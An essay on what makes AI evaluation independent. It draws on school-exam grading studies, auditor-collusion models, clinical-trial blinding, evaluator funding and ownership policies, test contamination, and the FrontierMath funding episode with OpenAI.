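| 2010 | Own school grades and may re-score | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| 2011 | Own school grades, no re-scoring | 17.2% | 13.0% |
| 2012 | Trial schools' papers go to central sites | 0.4% | 12.3% |

In June 2013 every high school in the city used central grading, and the manipulation disappeared.

The 2012 comparison is good evidence for separation. Schools weren't assigned to the trial at random, but Dee and colleagues found no major differences between those that joined and those that didn't, and the rate hardly moved in the schools that kept grading their own papers. However, about 77% of the fall in the trial schools had happened a year earlier, while teachers were still grading their own school's pupils. Those teachers could no longer look at the total and go back for another point, and the newspaper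 stories may also have frightened them. No school tried central grading without the ban, so Dee and colleagues can't say whether it would have worked alone.

Surprisingly, the teachers do not seem to have inflated scores to protect their schools' reputations or raise their own pay. The estimated rate of inflation near the pass marks was 60% before the city's schools came under the federal and local accountability systems and 42% afterwards. In an experiment that offered schools up to $3,000 per staff member for meeting targets that included exam results, teachers raised 41% of the papers near the pass marks, compared with 44% in schools with no such offer. Rates were also similar in schools that the city had graded D or F and those it had graded A or B.

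Dee and colleagues suggest that the teachers acted mostly out of kindness, to spare pupils who missed the mark by a point or two. The habit also seemed to belong to particular groups of teachers, since it persisted in a subject when the same teachers stayed at the school and mostly did not when they left. Incentives can still matter. Earlier research by Jacob and Levitt, which Dee and colleagues cite, found cheating in roughly 5% of Chicago's elementary-school classrooms and a strong response to small changes in incentives. But a check for financial conflicts of interest would have missed most of what happened in New York.

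Raising scores out of kindness also hurt some pupils. A raised score increased a pupil's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points, but reduced the chance of meeting the requirements for a more advanced diploma by about 10 percentage points. Some pupils who would have failed and retaken the course instead moved on without a solid grasp of the basics.

An answer key alone would not have solved the problem, because someone who holds the answer sheets can change an answer as well as a grade. One chemistry exam in 2001 had only multiple-choice questions, and the number of scores still jumped at the pass marks, though less than on similar exams with open questions.

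### Outside examiners in Italy

Italian primary schools separated the work a little further than New York did. When second and fifth graders took national tests in 2010, the supervising teacher normally came from their school but taught neither their class nor the tested subject. This teacher and the class teacher copied the pupils' answers onto the official answer sheets. In 2,000 randomly selected classes out of about 30,000, the national testing institute, INVALSI, had an outside examiner supervise the test and report the answers instead. Most of these examiners were retired teachers or teachers from other kinds of school.

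Bertoni, Brunello and Rocco (2013) found in *When the Cat Is Near, the Mice Won't Play* that the share of correct answers in fifth-grade mathematics was 3.6 percentage points lower in classes with an outside examiner than in schools without one, a relative fall of 5.5%. In the second grade, the gap was 5.4 points, or 8.5%. The fifth-grade effect ranged from 2.6% in northern Italy to 8.9% in the south.

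Nervousness is an unlikely explanation for the effect of outside examiners, because the fifth-graders who had one reported feeling calmer in a questionnaire. Their test answers also differed more from one another, as one would expect if they were copying less or getting less help, and their ranking within the class agreed better with the grades their teachers had given them earlier. Bertoni and colleagues reasonably conclude that the examiners reduced cheating, though they can't tell whether pupils or teachers had been doing it.

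Scores also fell slightly in other classes at the same schools, where no examiner was present. Perhaps teachers feared that the examiner might come in, or didn't want their class to look suspiciously better than the supervised one. The size of this spillover is uncertain because later work by Angrist and colleagues raised doubts about whether schools had always picked the supervised class at random. The schools themselves seem to have been chosen at random.

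Bertoni, Brunello and colleagues (2019), in *External Monitors and Score Manipulation in Italian Schools*, therefore compared whole schools in later years of the same tests to see whether one visit from a monitor had a lasting effect. In the year after a visit, an index of likely cheating was still 11.7% lower in mathematics and 8.5% lower in literacy. By the second year, they found no effect. They describe monitoring as a treatment of the symptoms rather than a cure.

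Much less depended on these tests than on the Regents exams, which pupils had to pass to graduate. Italian primary-school results had no formal effect on pay, budgets or pupils' careers, although schools could use good results to attract families, and teachers suspected that the ministry would one day use the results to judge schools. Angrist and colleagues blame much of the inflation on teachers who took little trouble over grading the open questions, so some of it may not have been favouritism. If so, the examiners may have helped partly by doing a tedious job properly. They both watched the pupils and handled the answers, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of having an outsider from that of having someone whose only task that day was the test.

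Outside examiners can also sympathize with the students they supervise. Bertoni and colleagues expected teachers to cheat more for disadvantaged classes, so scores in those classes should have fallen more when an examiner was present, but they found no such difference. One explanation they mention is that the examiners were also more lenient with those children. However, INVALSI checked the supervised classes for cheating and reported no sign of it.

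### The price of a checker's silence

Nobody had much reason to bribe an Italian examiner, but a developer with a valuable product might have more to gain from an evaluator willing to favor it. Economists have studied when supervisors will side with the people they supervise.

Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) models an owner, a worker and a supervisor. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof that the worker could easily produce more, and can hide this proof but can't forge it. The worker benefits if the proof stays hidden, and can offer the supervisor a share of that benefit. To prevent the deal, the owner must reward the supervisor for revealing the proof at least as much as the worker would pay to hide it, or reduce what the worker gains from secrecy. The model assumes that the worker and the supervisor can rely on each other to keep their bargain. If secret deals are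 risky or hard to arrange, a smaller reward is enough.

Suppose an honest report would cost a developer £1 million in sales, and the evaluator earns a £50,000 fee whatever it finds. The contract gives the evaluator no financial reason to prefer honesty to silence. The evaluator may well be honest anyway, out of principle or because its reputation is worth more than £1 million, but then the housing office is trusting in those motives rather than in the contract.

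A second check can reduce the reward for lying. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Fred Kofman and Jacques Lawarrée, 1993) studies a firm with an internal auditor, who may collude with the manager, and an external auditor, who doesn't collude but costs more. The external auditor doesn't have to check every report. In a simplified version of the argument, an internal auditor might gain £10,000 by lying but lose £100,000 if caught. If a recheck always exposes the lie, the auditor should stay honest as long as the chance of a recheck exceeds 10%. If the auditor can lose only £20,000, the firm has to recheck more than half of the reports. So occasional rechecks work only if the second auditor is honest and the penalty is heavy.

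Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort's *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999) comes closest to making the case for splitting the work. A single regulator who knows everything about a company can demand a lot for keeping quiet. If two regulators each learn only part of it, neither knows what the other has found, so neither can be sure how much its own silence is worth to the company. This weakens their bargaining position and makes it cheaper to keep them honest. The benefit depends on the regulators not sharing what they know and negotiating together, and there is no benefit if they would have acted in the public interest anyway.

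In AI evaluation, testers and graders who talk to one another will catch more honest mistakes, such as a broken prompt or a wrong answer key, but they will also find it easier to agree on a convenient result. A shared written record that outsiders can read would probably reduce this danger, though it would take time and sacrifice some secrecy.

The models support the assumption that collusion is harder than acting alone, but only under these conditions. They also describe people who deliberately trade favours, whereas the New York teachers didn't need a secret contract because they already wanted the same thing.

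### Assessors who don't know which treatment they are judging

Medicine has a way to protect a result even when an interested party does much of the work. The US Food and Drug Administration asks drug companies to conduct trials of their own products under the slogan "trust, but verify", which the Ribbonfarm essay calls one of the agency's favourites. In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients get the new treatment and which get the alternative. An assessor then judges whether each patient has improved. An assessor who doesn't know which treatment each patient got is *blinded*, and so can't tell which patients to rate generously, even if they hope the new treatment works.

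*Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) covers 21 trials, with 4,391 patients, in which both blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a wound had healed. Comparing assessors within the same trial is better than comparing different trials, because the patients and the treatment are the same.

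They measured the effect of each treatment with an odds ratio, which is the odds of failure in the treated group divided by the odds in the other group. The odds are the number of patients who fail divided by the number who don't, so a ratio below 1 favours the new treatment. On average, the odds ratio from unblinded assessors was 0.64 times the one from blinded assessors, so the treatments looked considerably better to people who knew which patients had received them. The 95% interval runs from 0.43 to 0.96, so the size of the bias is quite uncertain.

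Very few judgements had to change to produce this difference. In the median trial, reclassifying 3% of the patients would have removed it. Suppose a trial has 100 patients in each group, and 40 treated patients and 50 control patients fail to recover. The odds ratio for failure is (40/60)/(50/50), or 0.67. If an assessor generously counts six of the 40 treated failures (3% of all 200 patients) as successes, the odds ratio falls to 0.52.

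Agreement between assessors can also be high despite such a bias, because an overall agreement rate doesn't show whether the errors favour one side. In the 12 trials with the necessary data, blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on a median of 78% of patients. They disagreed more often about treated patients, for whom the unblinded assessors recorded 35% fewer failures than the blinded ones, compared with 18% fewer in the other group.

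Hróbjartsson and colleagues also rated how involved each unblinded assessor was in the trial, as a rough measure of how much the assessor wanted the treatment to succeed. They found no significant link between involvement and the size of the bias, though with only 21 trials they could easily have missed one. Still, the finding fits the evidence from New York that people can lean towards a result without any obvious gain from it.

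By contrast, *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (2020) reports no evidence of an average difference in estimated treatment effects between trials with and without blinding, whether of patients, healthcare staff or assessors. It concludes that blinding may matter less than people believe, but that other differences between the trials may also have hidden an effect. It recommends keeping blinding as a safeguard.

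The kind of outcome probably explains part of the disagreement. An assessor has little room to favour a treatment when the outcome is death. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, a review of earlier comparisons, found a negligible effect when it combined studies that mixed objective and subjective outcomes. It contrasts this with the result from Hróbjartsson and colleagues' trials, most of which required considerable judgement, and with a similar study of time-to-event outcomes, which measure how long it takes for a given event to happen to a patient. In both cases, unblinded assessors favoured the new treatment.

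Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, reviewed 47 studies. Three of them compared assessors within the same trials, 83 trials in all, and together gave a ratio of 0.86 (interval 0.81 to 0.92). This 14% exaggeration of the odds ratio is a more cautious estimate than 36%, and probably the better one to remember. Pitre and colleagues consider this evidence moderately certain, and the evidence from comparisons between different trials weaker.

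### From exam papers to AI systems

Blinding is the easiest of these safeguards to copy. An evaluator can remove the product's name from each answer and shuffle several systems' answers together before grading. The evidence suggests that this will matter most where grading takes judgement, such as deciding whether a system asked a resident for the right missing fact. It will matter less for multiple-choice answers, provided nobody with a stake in the result can alter them. Blinding can fail. Hróbjartsson and colleagues excluded trials whose assessors could work out the treatment, for example because an X-ray showed ceramic material from the new implant. A grader may likewise recognise a system by its style, or because it mentions its own name.

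The evidence from schools also suggests caution about dividing the work within one organisation. Having a separate team test a system is probably better than letting its builders test it themselves. But the team has the same employer, and its members may share their colleagues' hopes for the product. Their position is similar to that of the Italian teacher from another class, in whose presence scores were still several per cent too high. If the Italian effect is any guide, a single visit from an outside evaluator may not change much either. Developers revise their systems often, so a careful outside test of one version gives little assurance about how they will test the next.

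Some of the benefit may be available without a new organisation. New York removed most of the manipulation by forbidding teachers to regrade an exam paper after seeing its total score. A developer that reruns a test after a disappointing score has a similar opportunity to manipulate the result, which a rule fixing the number of runs beforehand would remove. New York could enforce its rule by issuing orders to every school, but a housing office would have to put such a rule in a contract with the developer and would then need a way to check how many runs there had been.

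The problem would also be harder to detect. New York's manipulation was visible because there were over a million papers and the teachers aimed precisely at fixed pass marks. Dee and colleagues point out that their method can't separate leniency spread evenly over all the scores from real differences in ability. AI developers usually publish only a few scores per product, often with no pass mark, so a developer that made every score three points too high would leave no telltale spike in the results.

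The sizes of these effects don't carry over to AI evaluations. Italian children got 5.5% fewer answers right under supervision, but that is not a reason to lower a developer's score by 5.5%. Teachers and developers have different motives, and programs often grade AI answers, with biases that may have nothing to do with kindness or hope.

These studies also cover only some of the jobs that a developer might give up. In both New York and Italy, the schools ran or graded the tests but did not write the questions, so the studies measured the benefit of moving supervision and grading to outsiders when the test author was already separate. An AI developer can often choose which benchmark to report, or write its own. The housing office can't learn from the school studies how much it would gain by having someone other than the developer write the questions.

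## What makes an evaluator independent

The Italian examiners were plainly outsiders, but AI evaluators are often less detached from developers. An evaluator may need the developer's permission to use a model, may take donations from the developer's employees, and may work in the same building as some of them.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) calls an evaluation independent if neither the developer nor the infrastructure provider has undue influence over its methods, conclusions or publication. Infrastructure here means everything an evaluation runs on, including computing power, model access, test data, software and funding.

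A developer's influence on an evaluation is undue if the evaluator gives way because it fears losing a fee or its access. A developer that reads a draft report and points out that the tester used the wrong prompt format also influences the report, but improves it. Readers usually can't tell which kind of influence occurred, so it's more practical to ask who could apply pressure.

Adan and colleagues add that an independent evaluator must be able to run and repeat its tests, and must last long enough to keep assessing new systems. A tenants' charity with no computers and a year's funding may be free to say what it thinks, but it will need someone else to run its tests, and whoever runs them gains influence over the result.

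### External, informed, competent and open

An external evaluator is a different organisation from the developer, but it may still depend on the developer financially, as a consultancy does when it earns most of its income from that developer. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), an account of a workshop, calls outside evaluations crucial partly "because they are independent from company interests". This independence is often hoped for, but using an external evaluator does not guarantee it.

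Access is also different from independence. Kenyan researchers at Qhala criticised HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, for neglecting tropical diseases and relying on Western clinical assumptions. They worked from public documents, ran no models, and published without constraints from a funder. An evaluator working inside OpenAI would have far more access, but OpenAI would decide how much access to give.

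Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence as separate requirements. Under the independence requirement, evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Someone can meet one requirement without the other, for example by having no connection to the company but not knowing how to test a model.

Disclosing a conflict of interest lets readers see it but doesn't remove it. If a grader discloses that she owns shares in the developer, a housing office that uses her grades can discount them, but it will have to guess by how much.

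Independence is easier to judge when broken into questions that a reader can ask of any evaluator:

1. Who owns or governs it?
2. Who pays it?
3. Who chooses what it tests, and how?
4. Who supplies its computing power and its access to the model?
5. Who can stop or change what it publishes?
6. Can it carry on after a finding that the developer dislikes?

### Owners and rivals

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has produced two documents that address these questions. AEF-1 (Stosz et al., 2025) is a standard that sets minimum conditions for calling an outside evaluation independent. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter from September 2026 with more than 100 signatories, concerns evaluators who work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models.

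The letter has a stricter rule on ownership than AEF-1. Under the letter's rule, such companies should not own or govern the evaluator, or have other significant business with it. According to *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, a critical essay by Bak-Coleman (2026), AEF-1 requires an evaluator to disclose if a competitor of the developer owns part of it, but does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling it.

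Scale AI shows why the letter's rule needs to cover both ownership and other business. The company sells training data to AI developers and also publishes leaderboards, which rank models by their benchmark scores. In June 2025 Meta, whose own models compete in such rankings, bought 49% of Scale, and Scale's chief executive moved to Meta. The purchase isn't evidence that Scale altered a ranking, but anyone reading the leaderboards afterwards had to consider that a competitor owned nearly half of the company publishing them. Someone could argue that a 49% stake falls short of ownership, but the part of the rule about other business would still apply. It would have raised doubts about Scale even before Meta's purchase, because the company was already selling data to developers whose models it ranked.

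Also in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models and published the results. Both had the expertise and computing power that many outside evaluators lack. However, each had a commercial reason to be harsh on its rival and a diplomatic reason to be lenient, since the rival was about to publish findings about it in return. Readers can't tell which motive had more influence. Although each company was external to the one it tested, the exercise would fail the letter's ownership test because both were developers of leading models.

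### Money and personal ties

The letter also rules out any payment that depends on what the evaluator finds, but not an ordinary fee for the evaluation. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) justifies this by comparison with established industries, where evaluators earn a living from their work. Apollo refuses fees that depend on the outcome, as well as grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate.

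These rules remove the most direct reason to favour a customer, but the evaluator may still hope for another contract. It can reduce the influence of that hope by limiting how much it earns from developers. FAR.AI's *We are committed to transparency*, for example, caps revenue from commercial AI developers at 10% of the organisation's annual total, so losing all of them as customers would hurt the organisation but not close it.

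METR and Transluce, two nonprofit evaluators, have different policies on money from AI developers and their employees. METR states that it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of the leading ones. Its money comes mostly from foundations and individuals, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* allows money from developers and their employees, including payment for evaluations, as long as Transluce discloses what share of its revenue comes from them. In 2025, unconditional donations from OpenAI employees made up 6% of Transluce's revenue, and those from Anthropic employees made up 32%. Transluce took no money from the companies themselves and, when it last updated the policy, had never carried out a paid evaluation.

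METR's rule is safer for a reader who wants to know whether an evaluator could offend Anthropic without endangering its own funding. The donors who work at Anthropic gave from their personal holdings, which may well include shares in the company. They don't necessarily want a favourable report, and some may give because they want the company watched, but an organisation that loses a third of its revenue has a serious problem whatever its donors' reasons. Transluce deserves credit for publishing the figures that make this criticism possible. It also refuses any funding that would give the funder editorial control or put a line of research off limits.

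The difference is smaller for other resources. METR uses what it calls "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models, for evaluations, research and engineering. Transluce may accept computing credits if it discloses them. In both cases a developer can raise or lower the evaluator's costs without giving it money.

Donors who don't work for a developer may also have a stake in an evaluator's findings. Bak-Coleman complains that AEF-1 lets evaluators' donors hold undisclosed interests in AI companies. METR's public statement about donations mentions employees but not investors. Donors can also have an interest in findings that count against developers. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and has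 funded much of the work on catastrophic risks from AI. A funder who fears such risks might be more willing to renew a grant after an alarming report than after one that found little. That would make the evaluator more willing to criticise developers, but the evaluator would still have a stake in the result.

Rules about financial interests are easier to write than rules about relationships. Apollo bars anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from taking part in its evaluation. AEF-1 includes an employment check, but Bak-Coleman objects that it misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Bak-Coleman gives a hypothetical example of what this could allow. A man leaves an AI company, gives his shares to his sister and starts an evaluator with money from their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his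 salary.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that the head of Guidelight, an organisation in this field, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics, and that the same people serve on the boards and staffs of several evaluators. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre where some of those employees also work. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes this disclosure and argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR from assessing Anthropic.

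The kindness of New York's teachers is a reason to take friendships and past employment at a developer seriously. But a ban on everyone with such ties would exclude many of the people who know how the developer's systems work. Keeping shareholders out of an evaluation is much less disruptive, because they can usually sell their shares or work on another project. For friendships, a more practical safeguard is to have a second person, from a different social circle, grade the results as well.

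### Control over the design and over the machines

Adan and colleagues focus less on money than on who controls each part of the work. Their framework distinguishes *design authority*, the power to decide what to test, what counts as harm and how to score it, from *infrastructure authority*, which is control of the computing power, data, funding and model access. Someone can have one without the other. If the tenants' charity writes the housing office's 500 questions but the developer runs them on its own computers, the charity has much of the design authority but no infrastructure authority.

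The study covers 12 African AI evaluation projects carried out between November 2022 and December 2025. To select them, the researchers examined 47 of more than 200 candidate sources in detail. Three researchers separately classified each project from its public documents, then discussed disagreements until they reached consensus.

| Who designed the evaluation | Who controlled the infrastructure | Projects | Independence of African participants |
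|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | Outsiders | Multilingual joint test; medical study by Georgia Tech and Google; Barcelona ultrasound study | None in the joint test; not assessed in the other two |
| Shared | Outsiders | Kenya's part in a joint test of AI agents | Minimal |
| African teams | Outsiders | Uhura, AfroBench, IrokoBench | Partial |
| African team | Partly the team | Lelapa AI | Partial |
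| African teams | The same teams | Sunbird AI, SAfriSenti | High |
| African teams | No models run | Qhala's critique; a Rwandan review of AI in universities | In their own analysis only |

The only two teams with high independence, Sunbird AI and SAfriSenti, controlled both the design and the infrastructure of their evaluations. Teams that controlled only the design had at most partial independence. The Uhura team, for example, translated two English benchmarks into six African languages and published its results freely. But it tested OpenAI's models with credits from OpenAI, could see only the models' inputs and outputs, and would have had to stop if developers had withdrawn access. Several team members also worked for OpenAI.

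This pattern follows partly from how Adan and colleagues define independence, as they acknowledge. They include the ability to run and repeat tests, so a team without infrastructure can't score highly. They also count a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control, because the funder can't withdraw it at will during the funded period, but count a cloud company's credits as only partly so. Sunbird, which used a grant from the Hewlett Foundation, therefore ranks above Lelapa, which used free credits from Microsoft. This distinction is reasonable for a single project, but over ten years a team that needs its grant renewed may be no freer than one that needs more credits.

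Computing costs in these cases were surprisingly low. Sunbird needed only about 20 hours on high-end processors. The SAfriSenti team, at South African universities, used its own hardware and paid cloud services with no outside funding, though it relied on volunteers to label its data. The Barcelona study used ultrasound scans from hospitals in five African countries, but researchers in Spain did all the computing and analysis. They needed only one consumer graphics card, so the cost of hardware can't have been what kept the hospitals from doing that work.

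Adan and colleagues examined three joint tests by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes) to find out whether the same division appears where money is less scarce. The network's ten members are mostly rich countries. In all three tests, the institutes that led the work also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results.

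Kenya is the network's only African member. In the multilingual exercise of February 2025, Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages and wrote the guide for judging the answers, while Kenya judged the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them. In July 2025 the network tested AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Kenya had a bigger role this time and built ten new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, along with the tools for them, but Singapore still ran these tasks on its own platform and set the scoring. Four institutes contributed substantially to the exercise's design without leading it, and of these only Kenya had no record of running a model.

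Automated graders disagreed with human reviewers on 15% to 41% of judgements in the July exercise, depending on the grading model, and the disagreement was usually highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The Kenyan team was well placed to notice faults in the Kiswahili grading but did not control the graders. The records can't show that a different division of labour would have prevented the errors.

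National income doesn't fully explain who ran the models, since Canada has no recorded runs in any of the three exercises either. Reports may leave out some of what the smaller participants did, and Canada or Kenya may have preferred to specialise. Still, the published record gives no reason to think that Kenya was able to repeat and check the test, though a reader who saw Kenyan staff among the authors could easily assume it was.

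AEF-1 addresses some of the same issues for a single evaluation. Adan and colleagues say it requires that the evaluator have at least open-ended freedom to question the model, and preferably access to its internal workings. The evaluator also needs enough computing power and time, and control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of results. None of the eight African-involved evaluations that Adan and colleagues could compare with AEF-1 documented all of these conditions, though they think few academic evaluations anywhere would. They also warn that organisations which already had the infrastructure wrote most of the standards. METR, for example, reports in its *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) that its staff contributed to AEF-1.

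Software is part of the infrastructure too. Suppose a developer buys the company whose program the housing office's testers use to run questions and record answers. The testers still own their questions and choose their methods, but a competitor of the other products' developers now maintains the program and may be able to see the results. The purchase matters little if the testers can inspect the code and keep using a copy on their own computers, but if the program runs only on the seller's computers, they may have to find another before the next test.

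### Publication and the next invitation

An evaluator that controls everything up to the final report can still lose its independence if the developer decides what the report may include. The Forum's letter would let a developer remove material only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety, and only through a time-limited process. FAR.AI similarly may withhold a finding to prevent harm, for example until a developer has fixed a vulnerability, but not to spare a company embarrassment in the market. It has turned down contracts that would have restricted its right to publish.

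Evaluators sometimes accept limits on their independence. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from November 2026, lets OpenAI request the removal of any non-public information and forbids publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

A developer can also influence an evaluator by deciding whether to invite it back. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't deal with this, because a standard for one evaluation doesn't govern access to the next. Gyges makes the same complaint about METR, whose authority at Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. To address this, the letter calls for protection against retaliation, including lawsuits, and for funding that continues after an unflattering report, but it has no means of enforcing either.

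Some organisations could survive being shut out by AI developers. Buck, who works at the AI safety group Redwood Research, wrote on the forum LessWrong that this would be unwelcome but "by no means an existential threat" to Redwood, which isn't very dependent on official relationships with developers. The threat would be much greater to an organisation whose main work is testing unreleased models.

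### Whether full independence is possible

Sceptics can object that nobody meets all these conditions. Developers employ many of the leading experts and control access to their own models, so an evaluator with no ties to them would lack expertise or access to the models.

This is a good objection for unreleased models and for questions about training data, which an outsider can't answer without the developer's help. It is weaker for products already on sale. The housing office's testers can buy access like any other customer, and they don't need a former employee of the developer to ask 500 questions about rent support. Some developers also publish their models' weights, the numerical values inside the model, so anyone with enough computing power can download and run the models. Singapore used two of these open-weight models in the multilingual exercise, and neither developer could have stopped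 the test by closing an account.

A developer can keep control of its model without controlling the rest of the evaluation. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how AVERI, an outside evaluator, tested Google's Gemini with prompts that Google was not allowed to see. Readers still had to place some trust in Google, but Google couldn't prepare the model for those prompts.

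Partial independence can block some kinds of distortion but not others. An evaluator that uses its own questions can prevent the developer from picking easy ones. A right to publish stops the developer from suppressing a bad result, but the evaluator still can't report a run it never saw.

A simple calculation shows how much a compromised report can still be worth. Suppose that half of all products are good enough for the housing office, and that an evaluator always discovers which ones are but reports a fraction *h* of the bad ones as good. The chance that a product with a good report really is good is then

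0.5/(0.5 + 0.5*h*) = 1/(1 + *h*).

If half of all products are good and the evaluator covers up for every bad one, a product with a favorable report has a 50% chance of being good, so the office learns nothing from the report. The chance rises to 67% if the evaluator covers up for half of the bad products, and to 91% if it covers up for one in ten. An unfavorable report is reliable in all of these cases, because this evaluator never has a reason to invent one.

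The office won't know *h*, but the six questions can help it guess whether *h* is closer to a half or a tenth. They also indicate which way an error is likely to go. An evaluator's criticism is more credible than its praise if it depends on the developer, and the reverse is true if it is a rival.

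## Who writes the questions and who can see them

The school studies did not settle how useful it is to have outsiders write a test. AI researchers have more experience with this, going back to the 1980s.

### A common test for rival teams

In 1987 the US defence research agency DARPA began organising most of the speech and language research it funded around formal tests, to guard against fraud. A team demonstrating a speech recognition program also chose the recordings, so it could easily make the program look impressive.

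In what became known as the common task method, every team worked on the same problem, and NIST, the government standards body, held the test data and scored the results. For a 1998 test of transcribing broadcast news, NIST gave the teams two 90-minute sets of recordings that it had assembled from randomly selected stories. NIST's *SDR Evaluation Approach* describes a similar division of work for searching through recorded speech. NIST defined the task, wrote the queries and judged which recordings were relevant to each one, while the teams ran their own systems and sent in the output.

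The developers therefore still ran the tests themselves. A dishonest team could have paid someone to listen to the recordings and type them out, but it couldn't choose easy recordings or mark its own work. The arrangement also made it much easier for teams working on the same task to compare methods and learn from one another.

### How test questions get into training data

The developer of a language model can train it on the test by accident, whereas a team in 1998 would have had to cheat on purpose.

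Suppose the tenants' charity puts its 500 questions and answers online so that anyone can check them, and a few websites copy them. Some months later, the developer collects text from the web, including those pages, to train its next model. Training adjusts the model to predict the next word of each text, and passages that appear several times are especially easy to memorise. The new model can then reproduce the charity's answers, but that doesn't help a resident whose case isn't among the 500.

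Contamination can predate the benchmark. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 blog post for the machine learning conference ICLR, points out that the problems in the MATH benchmark came from American contests that were already on the web. It's also hard to say where contamination begins. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Adamczewski and Bloom cite a lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao on the range of possibilities, from repeating a published solution to combining known results in a new way, which is a large part of what mathematicians do.

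The usual protection is a held-out test set, whose questions the test author keeps from the developer so that they can't end up in the training data. Running the test can expose the questions, though, because a tester who reaches a model through an API sends every question to the developer's computers. The correct answers aren't sent, and some developers promise not to keep records of the questions, but the tester has to trust that promise. With an open-weight model, the tester can avoid the problem by running the model on computers the developer doesn't control.

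A developer that can see the test can also raise its reported score without training on the questions, by testing several versions of a model and releasing the one that scores best. For example, it might have 290 test problems with their solutions and build 20 versions, each with a 20% chance of solving any given problem. The standard error of each score is √(0.2 × 0.8/290), or about 2.3 percentage points. If the scores vary independently, the best of the 20 will be about 1.87 standard errors above average, or 24.4%. The developer can truthfully report that score, but the same version would score about 20% on new problems.

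### FrontierMath

In November 2024 Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. More than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems. They signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch told them not even to email the problems to each other. Earlier models could solve no more than 2%. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved 25.2%.

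The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Epoch revealed its connection with OpenAI the same day, in a footnote thanking the company for its "support in creating the benchmark". Many of the mathematicians still didn't know, according to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a LessWrong post that brought the matter to wider attention in January 2025. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied there that, until around the launch of o3, the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing who was paying or that OpenAI could see much of the data. He said that not negotiating harder had been a mistake.

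Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It could see all of them and their solutions, except for the solutions to 50, which Epoch would withhold. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. Epoch was also still finishing the set of 50, although Besiroglu's comments had led some readers to think it already existed. So when OpenAI announced a score of 25.2%, Epoch had no held-out problems to check it with.

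None of this shows that OpenAI cheated. The company had agreed, only verbally, not to train on the problems, and one of its researchers, Nat McAleese, said publicly that it had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 at all. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the score but said that Epoch couldn't vouch for it before running its own test. Some people on LessWrong wanted the promise in writing. One of the mathematicians replied that a written promise wouldn't reassure them much, because they didn't see how anyone could check it and because developers often fail to notice what they are training on.

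Other critics cared less about whether the score was right. They suspected that OpenAI would run the test repeatedly on experimental models to find out which ideas worked, and so make faster progress. One commenter thought that some of the mathematicians had taken part to warn the world about dangerous abilities. Those mathematicians could feel misled even if every published score was accurate.

When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and got about 10%, compared with the 25% OpenAI had claimed (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"*). There are innocent explanations for the gap. In BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*, Epoch says the two tests may have used different sets of problems, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested an early o3, says the released model was smaller.

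Epoch's later results are better evidence because they compare scores on problems whose solutions OpenAI has with scores on problems whose solutions it lacks. Tier 4 is a later set of especially hard problems. The figures come from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

| OpenAI model | Problems | Solved, where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved, where only Epoch has them |
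|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

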